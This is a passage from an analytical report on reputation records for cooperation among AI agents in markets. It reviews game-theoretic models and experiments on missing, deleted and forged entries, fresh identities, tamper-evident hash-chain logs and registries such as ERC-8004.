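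Stronger incentives could explain much of ALIGN's advantage. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains from cooperating only if defecting would lower its next three partners' chance of cooperating by about 26 percentage points. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, receiving help is worth 5 points, the log is permanent, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose an agent alternates between giving and receiving help, as in their calculation. If refusing to help permanently lowers its chance of receiving help by as little as 0.4 percentage points, it loses more than the 1 point it saves. The agent therefore has reason to help even if it thinks hardly anyone reads the log.

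Payoffs explain RepuNet's results less well. Compared with mutual cooperation, an agent in RepuNet gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each later round of mutual defection. Two grim-trigger agents can therefore cooperate if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as with the standard payoffs. Partner choice and the altruistic agents are more plausible explanations.

Mixed groups probably made cooperation harder in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so if one decides that a good reputation is worth having, the others probably will too. In a mixed group, some models defect early, and the rest have to guess how each new partner will interpret a record. Evaluations may help because they record whether the writer approved of an action, whereas a reader of Tewolde and colleagues' records has to judge for itself whether a defection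 was a justified punishment. Zhu and colleagues' test with single digits supports this explanation, but only for groups of one model.

Such comparisons between studies are rough, because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 91% of its decisions in Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma without a log. In Ren and colleagues' version without reputation, the rate was only 9%, even though half the agents had altruistic descriptions. The two studies used different payoffs, prompts and lengths of play. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by raising the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 in Tewolde and colleagues' mixed groups while keeping the records the same.

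### From toy games to deployed agents

Agents in a real market may behave quite differently from the players in these games, because they act for clients and spend real money, and their operators give them tools, memory and instructions. Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for agents with extra training or supporting software. They also suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears often in training data.

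These studies are also limited by the age of their models. The most recent, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025, so a market operator today would probably use newer ones. Newer models might be better at seeing the value of a good record, or better at exploiting partners who trust one.

The best reply to this objection is that deployed agents face the same basic task. An agent that looks up a stranger in ERC-8004 also receives past ratings as data and must decide whether to trust the other party. Tewolde and colleagues made that task unusually easy, with short, true records and exactly known payoffs, but the agents still missed most of the possible gain from cooperation. An operator can't assume that agents will do better with longer records and uncertain payoffs. ALIGN also improved results outside abstract games, in a simulated market where sellers could offer products of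 high or low quality.

This reply is convincing as a warning that publishing accurate records does not guarantee cooperation, since one clear failure is enough to show that. It does not justify applying any of the measured rates to a real market, because GPT-4o mini's behaviour changed so much between two versions of the same game. Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain, as the conflicting results on the discount factor show. Operators therefore need to test their chosen models in mixed groups, with payoffs and records like those in their own market.

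## Records with missing or unseen entries

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, software wrote the records, so they contained every action in the rounds they covered. In an open market, entries may be missing or unseen. A server may crash before it logs a trade, a victim may not bother to complain, and two buyers may consult different registries. Defectors benefit from these gaps even if they didn't cause them.

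### How missing entries weaken deterrence

Suppose that each defection enters the record with probability q, that all readers see the same record, and that one recorded defection brings punishment for life. Under the standard payoffs, cheating still gains 1 at once, but the cheat loses 1 in each later round only if the entry appears:

expected loss later: q × δ/(1 − δ)

Cheating brings no net gain if this loss is at least 1, which means **δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)**. The same threshold applies to an agent that plans to keep cheating until an entry appears, because each further defection brings the same gain at the same risk.

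| Share of defections recorded (q) | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Expected life in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 101 |

Deterrence weakens gradually, and market size still does not matter. Private memory is a special case of the same formula. In a market of N agents, a cheat has a 1/(N − 1) chance of meeting its victim in each later round, and setting q to that value gives the earlier threshold of (N − 1)/N. A shared record that misses 99% of defections therefore deters cheating better than private memory does in a market of 1,000 agents.

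Gaps do more damage if bad marks expire. A mark that lasts n rounds takes at most n points from a cheat. If only a share q of defections is recorded, the expected loss is at most n × q, and even very patient agents aren't deterred unless that is greater than 1. The three-round label discussed earlier deterred cheating at a δ of about 0.54. It needs about 0.81 if half of all defections go unrecorded, and it deters nobody if the record catches a third or fewer. Longer marks make up for this, but they also lengthen the punishment of honest agents with false entries. Lenient thresholds also make gaps more damaging. If punishment starts at two recorded defections and half go unrecorded, a constant defector cheats four times on average before anyone responds.

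Losing an entry can also harm an agent that punished someone because of it. If C punishes A for cheating B and the registry then loses the entry about A and B, C will seem to have defected against an agent with a clean record. The entry for C's punishment can prevent this if it also stores A's standing at the time.

### Unobserved actions and failed lookups

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* compares two kinds of gap in a market where all agents share the same information. In the first, an agent's action goes unobserved, and the agent keeps its previous reputation. In the second, the agent's reputation exists but is unavailable when a partner needs it, so the partner must treat the agent as unknown.

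In this model, unobserved actions do not affect whether cooperation is stable, because they have two effects that cancel exactly. An offender regains its good standing as soon as someone observes it cooperating with a good partner. If observers see only half of all actions, a defection is half as likely to damage the agent's reputation, but the damage lasts twice as long on average because the action that would repair it may also go unseen.

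This is consistent with the condition δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), although the two seem to conflict. Under the standard payoffs, an offender trying to repair its reputation gets 0 instead of 2 in each round until someone observes it cooperating. Its expected loss is 2qδ/(1 − δ(1 − q)), which is at least 1 exactly when δ is at least 1/(1 + q). As δ approaches 1, any q above zero is enough. The players in the model never leave the market, but the paper warns that if players stay only briefly and observations are rare, those with bad reputations may not bother to cooperate. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reaches a similar conclusion for reputations that vary by degree, where unobserved actions mainly affect how reputations converge to a steady state.

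Failed lookups are more harmful. In the model from *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, a lookup succeeds with probability p, and a cooperator gives up c to give its partner a benefit b. Full cooperation requires agents to cooperate with partners whose lookups fail, since most of those partners are honest. A permanent defector then receives b whenever a lookup of its record fails and never gives up c, so it averages b(1 − p) a round. An honest agent averages b − c, which is higher only if **p × b > c**.

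With the standard payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1, more than half of all lookups must succeed. With b = 5, more than a fifth must. Greater patience and longer punishments do not help, because the defector earns its points from partners that cannot see its record. For the defector, a market where half the lookups fail is like the earlier market where half the agents cooperate with everybody. A registry that returns an agent's last known standing during an outage therefore does better than one that returns nothing.

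Harsher punishment can offset failed lookups. Suppose agents can give up α to take β from a partner in bad standing, instead of only refusing to cooperate. Cooperation can then be stable if p(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With the standard payoffs, α = 0.5 and β = 4, only one lookup in six has to succeed. While the threat works, agents rarely have to give up α, because hardly anyone is in bad standing.

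When honest agents get bad reputations by mistake, or when their attempts to cooperate often fail, agents give up some of their own payoff to punish each other so often that average payoffs can fall below those of universal defection. Costly punishment therefore suits markets where offenders are overlooked, but not those where honest agents are often mistaken for offenders.

### Why disagreement is worse

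So far, all readers have been missing the same entries. Now suppose that A has cheated B, and that X has seen the entry recording this but Y has not. X defects against A as punishment. To Y, this looks like an offence against an agent in good standing, so Y later defects against X. Agents that still consider X in good standing then mistake Y for a cheat.

Suppose each reader independently sees each entry with probability q. The share of the market that sees X punish A but does not see A's offence is q(1 − q), which is 9% at q = 0.9 and 25% at q = 0.5. If these readers defect against X from then on, X gets 0 instead of 2 whenever it cooperates with one of them. At q = 0.9, punishing A loses X an expected 0.7 points or so at δ = 0.8 and about 1.6 at δ = 0.9, before counting any further misunderstandings. Defecting against A gains X only 1 point. If cooperating with a cheat does not harm X's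 reputation, as under simple standing, X is therefore better off cooperating with A at δ = 0.9. Greater patience (a higher δ) strengthens deterrence when agents share a record, but here it also makes them reluctant to punish.

Disagreements can also start when everyone watches the same events. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, give an example in which three agents all think well of each other. One mistakes another's cooperation for bad behaviour and later refuses to cooperate with that agent. The other two then judge the refuser to be bad, although it was following the rule.

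### The leading eight with private opinions

The leading eight rules are well regarded because of how they performed in models where everyone agrees about who is good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested them without that assumption. Each of the 50 agents in the population kept its own list of who was good and who was bad. Agents not directly involved in an interaction saw it with 90% probability, and anyone who learned of an action misread it 5% of the time. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. The rules were tested one at a time, each competing with both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Agents imitated those with higher payoffs and occasionally tried a strategy at random.

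| Rule | Long-run share using the rule | Long-run share of unconditional defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing (L2) | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Judging (L8) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Staying (L7) | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing (L3) | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Stern judging (L6) | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Five of the eight rules sustained no cooperation. Judging survived only because its users came to regard everyone as bad, and so behaved exactly like defectors. L3 to L6 let defectors improve their reputations by cheating each other. When Hilbe and colleagues mixed equal numbers of rule-followers, cooperators and defectors, users of these four rules considered 31% to 50% of the defectors good.

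L1 and staying produced cycles in which unconditional cooperators replaced the rule's users, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the rule's users eventually returned. Defectors lasted the longest of the three.

Consistent standing did best. It resembles stern judging, except that an agent in bad standing that meets another must cooperate to regain good standing, rather than defect. But even with this rule, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. When everyone used it and saw every interaction, they still cooperated less than 70% of the time once errors exceeded 5%. Misreadings alone can therefore account for much of the lost cooperation, and a complete record would not prevent this if readers interpreted its entries differently.

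Hilbe and colleagues also analyzed what happens when everyone in a population considers everyone good, except that one agent considers one other bad. Under some rules full agreement always returns, but under others the population can end up with everyone considering everyone else bad. Populations using stern judging or judging were the least likely to recover, and the slowest. Those using consistent standing always recover, but so slowly that new errors occur in the meantime.

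### When private judgement can still work

Whether disagreements fade or accumulate depends on the rule. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, track the share of observers who consider each agent good. Suppose that a share s think well of X's partner, that everyone sees what X does, and that each observer misjudges it with probability e. Under stern judging, if X cooperates, the share that now think well of X is

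(1 − e)s + e(1 − s)

The distance of X's share from one half is 1 − 2e times the distance of its partner's share. If X defects, its share is the same distance from one half but on the opposite side. With 5% errors, each round of judgements removes a tenth of the remaining agreement. After 22 rounds, a market that started in complete agreement is split roughly 55 to 45 over every agent, and reputations carry almost no information.

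Under the simple standing rule, observers approve of cooperation whatever the partner's standing, so 95% of them approve of X whenever it cooperates, even if they previously disagreed about its partner. They can still disagree about a defection by X, but its next cooperative act restores its good standing with nearly all of them.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) prove that cooperation can be stable under such conditions. They compared all 16 rules for judging an agent by its action and its partner's standing, and asked whether a large population using one rule could resist a few agents using another. With 10% of judgements wrong, simple standing resisted all 15 other rules when the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost. Image scoring could invade it when the benefit was at most 1.1 times the cost, and unconditional cooperators could when the benefit was at least 20 times the cost. Fewer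 errors widened the range in which simple standing was stable. Stern judging was never stable, and universal defection was stable in every case.

These results differ from those of Hilbe and colleagues, in whose simulations simple standing almost vanished, largely because the starting points differ. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki assume that nearly everyone already uses the rule. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the population also drifted into universal defection from time to time, and simple standing could not recover from it. A market that already cooperates might therefore keep cooperating under simple standing, but the rule is unlikely to restore cooperation in a market full of defectors.

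Cooperation based on private judgement also requires observers' opinions to be correlated. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative rule of this kind is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent, as they are when only one observer sees each interaction. When X meets A, X wants to impress Y, who may be watching. But with independent opinions, X's view of A tells it nothing about Y's view of A, so X gains nothing by treating good and bad partners differently. It does best either to cooperate with everyone or to defect against everyone, depending on how much it benefits from a good reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's observers avoid this problem because they all watch the same actions, which keeps their opinions correlated. Agents that each read a different part of a record are close to the independent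 case, where cooperation fails.

### Restoring agreement by pooling opinions

Agents can also make their opinions more alike by sharing them. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, derive the minimum amount of gossip that makes cooperation stable. In their model, every agent judges each of the others from one randomly chosen interaction, and then the agents gossip. They either repeatedly adopt the opinions of random peers or, with probability Q, adopt the opinion of a single source. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that these two forms of gossip are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are rescaled. The minimum amount of gossip depends on the benefit and cost of cooperation, the rule for judging others and the error rates.

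If a fraction Q of agents consult a single source, two agents are certain to agree only if both consulted it, which has probability Q². Disagreement about any given agent therefore falls by 25% if half the agents consult the source, and by 81% if nine in ten do.

The next table shows the results of their equations for stern judging under the standard payoffs, with 2% of judgements wrong and no failed attempts to cooperate. The last column gives the payoff of a single unconditional defector among discriminators.

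| Agents consulting the source | Agents judged good | Discriminator's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| 75% | 91% | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| all | 98% | 1.98 | 1.08 |

Discriminators do better than defectors once about 52% of agents consult a shared source. Stern judging is useless when opinions are private, but it works well when most agents take their opinions from that source. Gossip probably matters less when agents can watch most of their group directly, as Wu and Silva's reinforcement learners could.

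A registry could serve as this source by publishing one standing for each agent, so that readers don't have to work it out from raw entries. The registry would still make mistakes, and everyone would copy them. In the last row of the table, all partners refuse the 2% of agents that the source has misjudged, until it judges them again.

### When reporting costs something

A registry can only publish what others report to it. A victim has little reason to report, because doing so mostly helps strangers while it bears any expense itself. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, measured how much this matters in an experiment with 360 students at the University of York.

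The students played in groups of eight, with a random partner each round and a 95% chance of another round. Two cooperators got 25 points each, two defectors got 10 each, and a lone defector got 30 while its partner got 5. After each round, players could report what their partner had done. The software allowed only truthful reports, so the experiment isolates the effect of missing reports. Reporting either was free or cost 1 point, worth less than a penny. Depending on the group, a report went either to the partner's next opponent alone or to all later opponents.

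Players reported 71.7% of actions when reporting was free and 20.7% when it cost a point, if only the next opponent saw the reports. With a permanent record, they reported 77.5% when it was free and 28.4% when it cost a point. Players cooperated 35% of the time without any reporting, 50% with free reports that only the next opponent saw, and 58% with free reports and a permanent record. When reports cost a point and only the next opponent saw them, cooperation was not significantly higher than without any reporting.

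The payoffs help explain that failure. A player gained 5 points by cheating a cooperator, but lost 15 in the next round if the next opponent learned of it and both then defected. Cooperators reported partners that had cheated them 76% of the time when reporting carried no penalty and 39% of the time when they lost a point for it. Even if every opponent who read such a report had punished the cheater, the expected loss from cheating would have been about 10.8 points without the reporting penalty and about 5.5 with it, barely more than the gain.

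A permanent record partly made up for the charge for reporting, because one report could influence many later opponents. Players needed time to learn to use it, but by the later games they cooperated almost as much as those who could report for free. The overall reporting rate was only 28.4%, but cooperators reported 56% of the defections they suffered, while players who had also defected reported only 14% of their partners' defections. Such a record would therefore include few justified punishments, because the punished partner has usually defected too.

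Kamei and Nesterov suggest that charges partly explain why reporting did not improve cooperation in an earlier experiment by Camera and Casari, where players always had to pay to report. AI agents may not mind the effort of reporting as people do, but an operator seeking maximum profit could still tell them to skip any report that costs money. In ERC-8004, clients normally pay a blockchain transaction fee to post feedback. For a translation worth a few cents, that fee could be a larger share of the gains from trade than the one point in fifteen that discouraged most of the students from reporting.

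## Deleted entries and fresh identities

A defector that can delete entries about itself removes only the bad ones, which does far more damage than a server crash that loses good and bad entries alike.

Suppose an agent cheats in one trade out of ten. If the record loses 10% of all entries at random, most of the agent's defections still appear, and deterrence barely weakens. If the agent chooses which 10% to delete, it can delete all its defections. This reduces q, the share of defections recorded, to zero, so the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + q) rises to 1 and no agent is patient enough to be deterred.

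Deletion also makes a clean record worthless as evidence, because any agent that cheats can delete the entries that show it. By contrast, when half of all entries vanish at random, an agent that cheated in all ten of its trades shows no defections only about one time in 1,000.

Online ratings may already be missing negative reviews. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) cites a finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found far more dissatisfied buyers. Pei also cites evidence that sellers bribe or harass customers who leave bad reviews.

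### Why rewards alone are not enough

Good entries might still be useful, because deleting a defection does not create a record of cooperation. Pei examines whether a market can sustain cooperation by rewarding agents for the good entries they keep.

The model has two large populations, and each round pairs members of one with members of the other at random. After each match, an agent sees the new entry about itself and either keeps or erases it. Its next partner sees the remaining entries, but not their dates, the agent's age or how many entries the agent erased. Pei has in mind sites such as Yelp, which displays a restaurant's ratings prominently but not how many people ate there, and where few readers check the date of every review.

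An agent that erases its latest entry has the same record as before, so partners can't threaten it with worse treatment than it already receives. They can only promise better treatment, and they can't keep promising more indefinitely.

Suppose an agent values a point next round at 0.9 points now, even if it is sure to survive. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating loses it 1 point. To make up for this, its average payoff per round must rise by at least 0.11 from then on. That average can't be below 1, which the agent can get by always defecting, or above 3, so it can rise by at most 2. This is enough to reward about 18 acts of cooperation over the agent's life. Once its record can't improve any further, the agent defects every time and erases the evidence.

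If agents live for 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate less than 2% of the time. Pei proves more generally that sufficiently long-lived agents almost always defect in every equilibrium. This holds even if the record is noisy or agents must pay a small charge to erase entries, such as a bribe to a reviewer.

The result requires agents to discount future payoffs for some reason other than the risk of leaving. Most models treat patience and survival as interchangeable, but Pei separates them. If agents discount only because they may leave, as in this report's earlier examples, a longer life also makes them care more about the future. The same calculation then allows about two acts of cooperation per round, which is more than an agent could perform. Software that trades every few seconds would hardly discount its next payoff, so it would have to make a huge number of trades before Pei's result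 applied.

But even very patient agents can't get close to full cooperation. If nearly everyone cooperated with an agent whatever it did, it could earn almost 3 points a round by defecting every time and erasing the record. It would then mostly defect, and its partners would have no reason to cooperate. Pei shows that this caps cooperation at a level below 100% that depends only on the payoffs, not on patience, lifespan or record-keeping rules.

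### How the payoffs matter when agents can erase

Whether any cooperation survives depends on g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l, the gain from defecting against a defector, with payoffs rescaled as before. Agents with the best records always defect. To reward them, partners must cooperate with them more than with agents who have worse records, and cooperating with a defector lowers a partner's payoff by l. If l is at least as large as g, a partner willing to accept that loss is also willing to cooperate with everyone else. Agents with the best records then get no special treatment, so nobody has a reason to earn such a record.

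If each partner's record lists only that partner's own actions, this argument rules out all cooperation in purifiable equilibria, meaning those that survive when each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways that others can't see. The result covers the standard payoffs, where g = l. With first-order records that nobody can erase, cooperation in strict equilibria required g < l.

For the case where g is greater than l, Pei constructs an equilibrium with some cooperation. Agents with no recorded acts of cooperation are "juniors", and those with at least one are "seniors". Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors.

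For example, suppose a lone cooperator gets 0.5 points instead of 0, the other standard payoffs stay the same, and agents again value a point next round at 0.9 points now if they survive. When agents live for five rounds on average, Pei's construction gives a market in which 23% of agents are juniors and about 19% of all actions are cooperative. When they live for 100 rounds on average, juniors would make up only about 1% of the market. A senior would then meet so few juniors that its status would be worth about 0.17 points, less than the 0.5 points a junior gives up by cooperating with a senior. Very short lives don't work either, because agents leave before they can benefit from seniority.

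Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that agents never cooperate if they can undo each update to their records. In the basic case, an agent's record counts its defections. The agent erases an entry whenever a higher count would harm it, so defecting earns it more points now without reducing what it earns later. They prove the same result for every first-order record.

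Both models assume a very large population, random matching, a constant risk of leaving and no common starting date. In both, partners see only each other's current records. The two results don't conflict, because Clark and colleagues consider only strict equilibria, and Pei's equilibrium isn't strict, since juniors are indifferent when they meet each other.

Pei's argument fails if readers can see when each entry was made or how many are missing, because erasing new entries then no longer leaves an agent's record unchanged. Showing only ratings from the last six months has a similar effect. An agent that erases every new rating would soon have an empty record, which partners could treat as a bad sign. Showing the last ten ratings, however old they are, doesn't help, since an agent with ten good ones can keep them by erasing whatever comes next. A window that works well against random errors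 can therefore fail against deletion if it counts entries instead of time.

### Systems that wipe old offences

A platform might also delete offences itself to give offenders a second chance. Li and Lukyanov (2025) study this in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, using the smallest possible record, a single mark that is either present or absent.

Each agent acts twice, once when young, with an old partner, and once when old, with a young partner. A young agent that defects against a cooperator gets a mark, which only its next partner sees. Honest agents cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. The other agents are strategic, and they always defect when old because they won't interact again. When young, a strategic agent may cooperate to avoid a mark, depending on how much it would lose if its partner defected.

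An old agent with no marks is more likely than average to be honest, because only strategic agents ever get marks. Wiping marks reduces the expected punishment for cheating and leaves more cheats among the unmarked, so cooperating with an unmarked partner becomes riskier.

The next table applies Li and Lukyanov's equations to a market in which 40% of agents are honest. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point, mutual defection gives 0, and defecting against a cooperator gives 1.5. The cooperator's loss in that case varies by agent, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

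| Marks wiped before the next match | Strategic young agents that cooperate with an unmarked partner |
|---|---|
| none | 41% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 17% or more | 0% |

Wiping one mark in six is enough to stop strategic agents from cooperating in this case, partly because their incentive to cooperate was already weak. If every mark is wiped, no strategic agent cooperates at any payoffs the model allows. When a lone defector gets more than 2 points, a market can have both a highly cooperative equilibrium and an uncooperative one, and wiping marks makes the cooperative one harder to reach.

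The model's records contain no errors, so honest agents never need forgiveness. This leaves out the best argument for wiping marks, which is that some are mistakes. The model also wipes marks before anyone has acted on them. The three-round label discussed earlier disappears too, but only after three partners have had the chance to punish the offender, and it still deters a patient agent. A forgiving platform should therefore let marks expire after a fixed period instead of removing them before they have had any effect.

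### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can't delete entries may be able to abandon its whole record by registering again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group expelled her, she turned up in others with new stories.

If agents can change their names freely and everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can cheat every round under a new name. Under the standard payoffs it gets 3 points every round, while an honest agent gets 2. A higher δ doesn't deter cheating, because cheating doesn't reduce the agent's later payoffs.

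An agent that takes a new name also loses its good entries, so this problem is easier to solve than the erasure of single entries. Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects, and this defection doesn't count as an offence. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans. A newcomer becomes a veteran after complying for one round.

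A veteran that cheats another veteran now gains 1 point, but has to return as a newcomer. If its next partner is a veteran, it gets 0 points instead of 2:

gain now: 3 − 2 = 1

expected loss next round: 2δ

Cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as with fixed names. A newcomer that skips its dues faces the same calculation, since it gets 1 point instead of 0 but has to start again.

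The threshold is slightly higher if newcomers are common. In Friedman and Resnick's model, new agents replace those that leave, so newcomers make up a share 1 − δ of the market. When the returning cheat meets another newcomer, it gets 2 points for mutual cooperation, whereas a veteran would have got 3 by collecting dues, so it loses only 1 point. The expected loss is then δ(1 + δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least about 0.62.

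### What suspicion does to honest newcomers

Honest newcomers owe the same dues as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. To limit the harm, Friedman and Resnick let a public random draw decide in which rounds veterans collect dues, and set the probability just high enough to deter cheating. At δ = 0.8, veterans need to collect in about 69% of rounds. A newcomer then loses about 1.1 points in its first round on average. It regains about half of that by collecting dues from others, so over an average life of five rounds it loses about 0.56 of the 10 points it would have earned under full cooperation.

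That burden seems modest, but it falls unevenly. An agent that trades once and leaves never recovers its dues. If operators start a new agent for every task, nearly every agent in the market is a newcomer with no later trades in which to recover them.

The dues newcomers face can be milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's check to clear. They also note that new sellers may have had to accept lower prices. Similarly, a new translation agent could deliver its first job before being paid.

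A market could avoid dues if everyone defected permanently after any defection, but a single accident would then end all cooperation, as with contagious punishment. A milder rule imposes dues on newcomers only after a round in which a veteran misbehaved. In a large market, however, someone makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers nearly always face them.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better than charging newcomers dues when the market is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to make a good reputation worth keeping. Letting veterans take points from newcomers creates this difference with the fewest defections. If newcomers instead start with small trades among themselves, nobody receives the value they forgo.

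An entry fee can replace dues, since a cheat would have to pay it again for each new name. At δ = 0.8, a fee worth 1.25 points would be enough under the standard payoffs. But a single fee doesn't suit everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, agents stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters 100 times more to poor agents than to rich ones. A fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating would be worth more than 100 points to the poor, who gain at most 10 points by joining.

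They instead prefer a name that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper so that the signature copies onto the letter inside. The applicant stays anonymous but can't get a second signed name, and everyone defects against unsigned names. Newcomers with signed names then don't have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. The scheme can fail if people lend each other their identities. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the operator's identity, because an operator can create new agents at will.

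### Logs that expose deletion

Fixed names also make it possible to catch agents that delete entries. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, and other computers check that log. Each computer signs its messages with a private key tied to a single identity.

The log is a hash chain. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so removing one entry changes every later hash. A cheat could delete an entry and recalculate the chain, so each computer attaches its latest hash, signed, to every message it sends. The recipient logs the message and returns its own signed hash as a receipt.

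In the example from the start of this report, Agent 10 cheated Agent 9 in round 8. If Agent 10 later deletes that entry, Agent 9 still holds a signed hash that covers it. Anyone can ask Agent 10 for the log up to that point and recalculate the hashes. If the result doesn't match the signed hash, Agent 10 has tampered with its log, and it can't blame anyone else because only Agent 10 could have produced the signature.

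Agent 10 might instead keep two logs, one to show Agent 9 and another to show everyone else. To detect this, PeerReview assigns each computer several others as witnesses. Partners pass the signed hashes they receive from a computer to that computer's witnesses, which then request one continuous log containing all of them, and an agent that has kept two versions can't produce it.

Witnesses also rerun a computer's software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. This check works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that picks its words partly at random doesn't, so the check would not work on it directly, although the hash chain would still work.

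Guaranteeing that witnesses eventually detect every observable fault is practical only for hundreds of computers, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers. The system can be much larger if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable. Old log entries must also be deleted eventually, but Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping them for months, since evidence that surfaces after an entry is gone may come too late.

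If Agent 10 ignores a request for its log, its partners can suspect it but can't prove anything, because a slow network looks the same. They can still refuse to deal with it until it answers. Even a perfect log can't show whether information from outside the system is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, a log can prove that Agent 10 delivered a translated file, but not that the translation was good.

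A hash chain does not reveal an entry that nobody wrote. PeerReview detects a missing entry if an honest partner has a signed hash or receipt for it. If both sides agree to keep an interaction out of their logs, and it affects no honest party's messages, no evidence of it exists.

In ERC-8004, a revoked rating stays visible with a flag, but a seller can still pay the client not to post a bad one, which has the same effect as erasing it in Pei's model. The registry could counter this by opening an entry when each trade begins and leaving it blank until the client rates the seller, so that readers could see how many ratings were missing. But honest sellers would also accumulate blanks, because many clients would skip a report that costs them something, as the students in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment usually did.

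## Forged accusations and forged praise

Readers can see that a blank entry is missing information, but a forged entry looks like any other. False praise protects cheats from punishment, and false accusations get honest agents punished.

### What each forgery does to incentives

False praise helps a cheat only if readers give weight to good entries, so it has no effect on a lifetime count of defections. Under a rule that punishes agents once 20% of their entries show defections, a cheat needs five false good entries for each defection, which lowers the share to one in six. If readers look only at the last ten entries, ten false ones push every real entry out of view. Xiong and colleagues put the median fee for posting feedback on Base, one of the blockchains that host ERC-8004, at 0.27 US cents, so even ten false entries cost less than three cents.

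Forged praise that hides a defection weakens deterrence just as failing to record the defection does. If forged praise hides half of all defections, the lowest δ that deters cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same increase calculated earlier for unrecorded defections.

False accusations need a separate calculation. Suppose that agents apply grim trigger to a shared record, and that in each round an honest agent receives a false mark with probability f. Suppose also that its partners all stay in good standing. A marked agent gets 1 point a round for life and an unmarked one gets 2, so good standing is worth 1 point in every round that the agent reaches without a mark. Its chance of reaching the next round unmarked is x = δ(1 − f). An agent that cheats gives up the extra point in all later rounds:

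gain now: 3 − 2 = 1

expected loss later: x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x)

Cheating brings no net gain if x = δ(1 − f) is at least 1/2. At f = 0.05, δ must be at least 0.53, compared with 0.5 when f = 0, so forged accusations at this rate hardly change the incentive to cooperate.

Forged accusations do far more damage to the agents themselves. An honest agent stays unmarked for n rounds with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls to 49% after 14 rounds, so just over half of all honest agents have a false mark by then. At δ = 0.99, an honest agent can expect about 117 points over its life, compared with 200 in a market without forgers and 100 in one where everybody defects.

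If forgers accuse everyone at this rate, an agent's partners don't stay in good standing either. At δ = 0.99, only 17% of the market is unmarked at any time. Good standing is then worth less, because an agent gets the extra point only when it meets an unmarked partner. The incentive to cooperate disappears once agents live for more than about 340 rounds on average. Expiring marks would limit the damage, as they do with honest errors.

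A forger can also gain just by threatening to give an agent a permanent mark. At δ = 0.8, the mark lowers the agent's expected payoff by 4 points, so the agent would do better to give the forger any amount less than 4 points than to receive the mark.

### Models in which agents lie about each other

According to the review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, almost all reputation models and experiments assume that gossip is honest, and most of the experiments give participants no incentive to lie.

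An early exception is *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors* (Nakamaru and Kawata, 2004), which simulates defectors that vouch for themselves. Randomly chosen pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each of 39 strategies combines rules for playing, starting rumours and passing them on. "Advisors" cooperate and warn others about defectors, while "liars" defect and tell everyone that they are cooperative.

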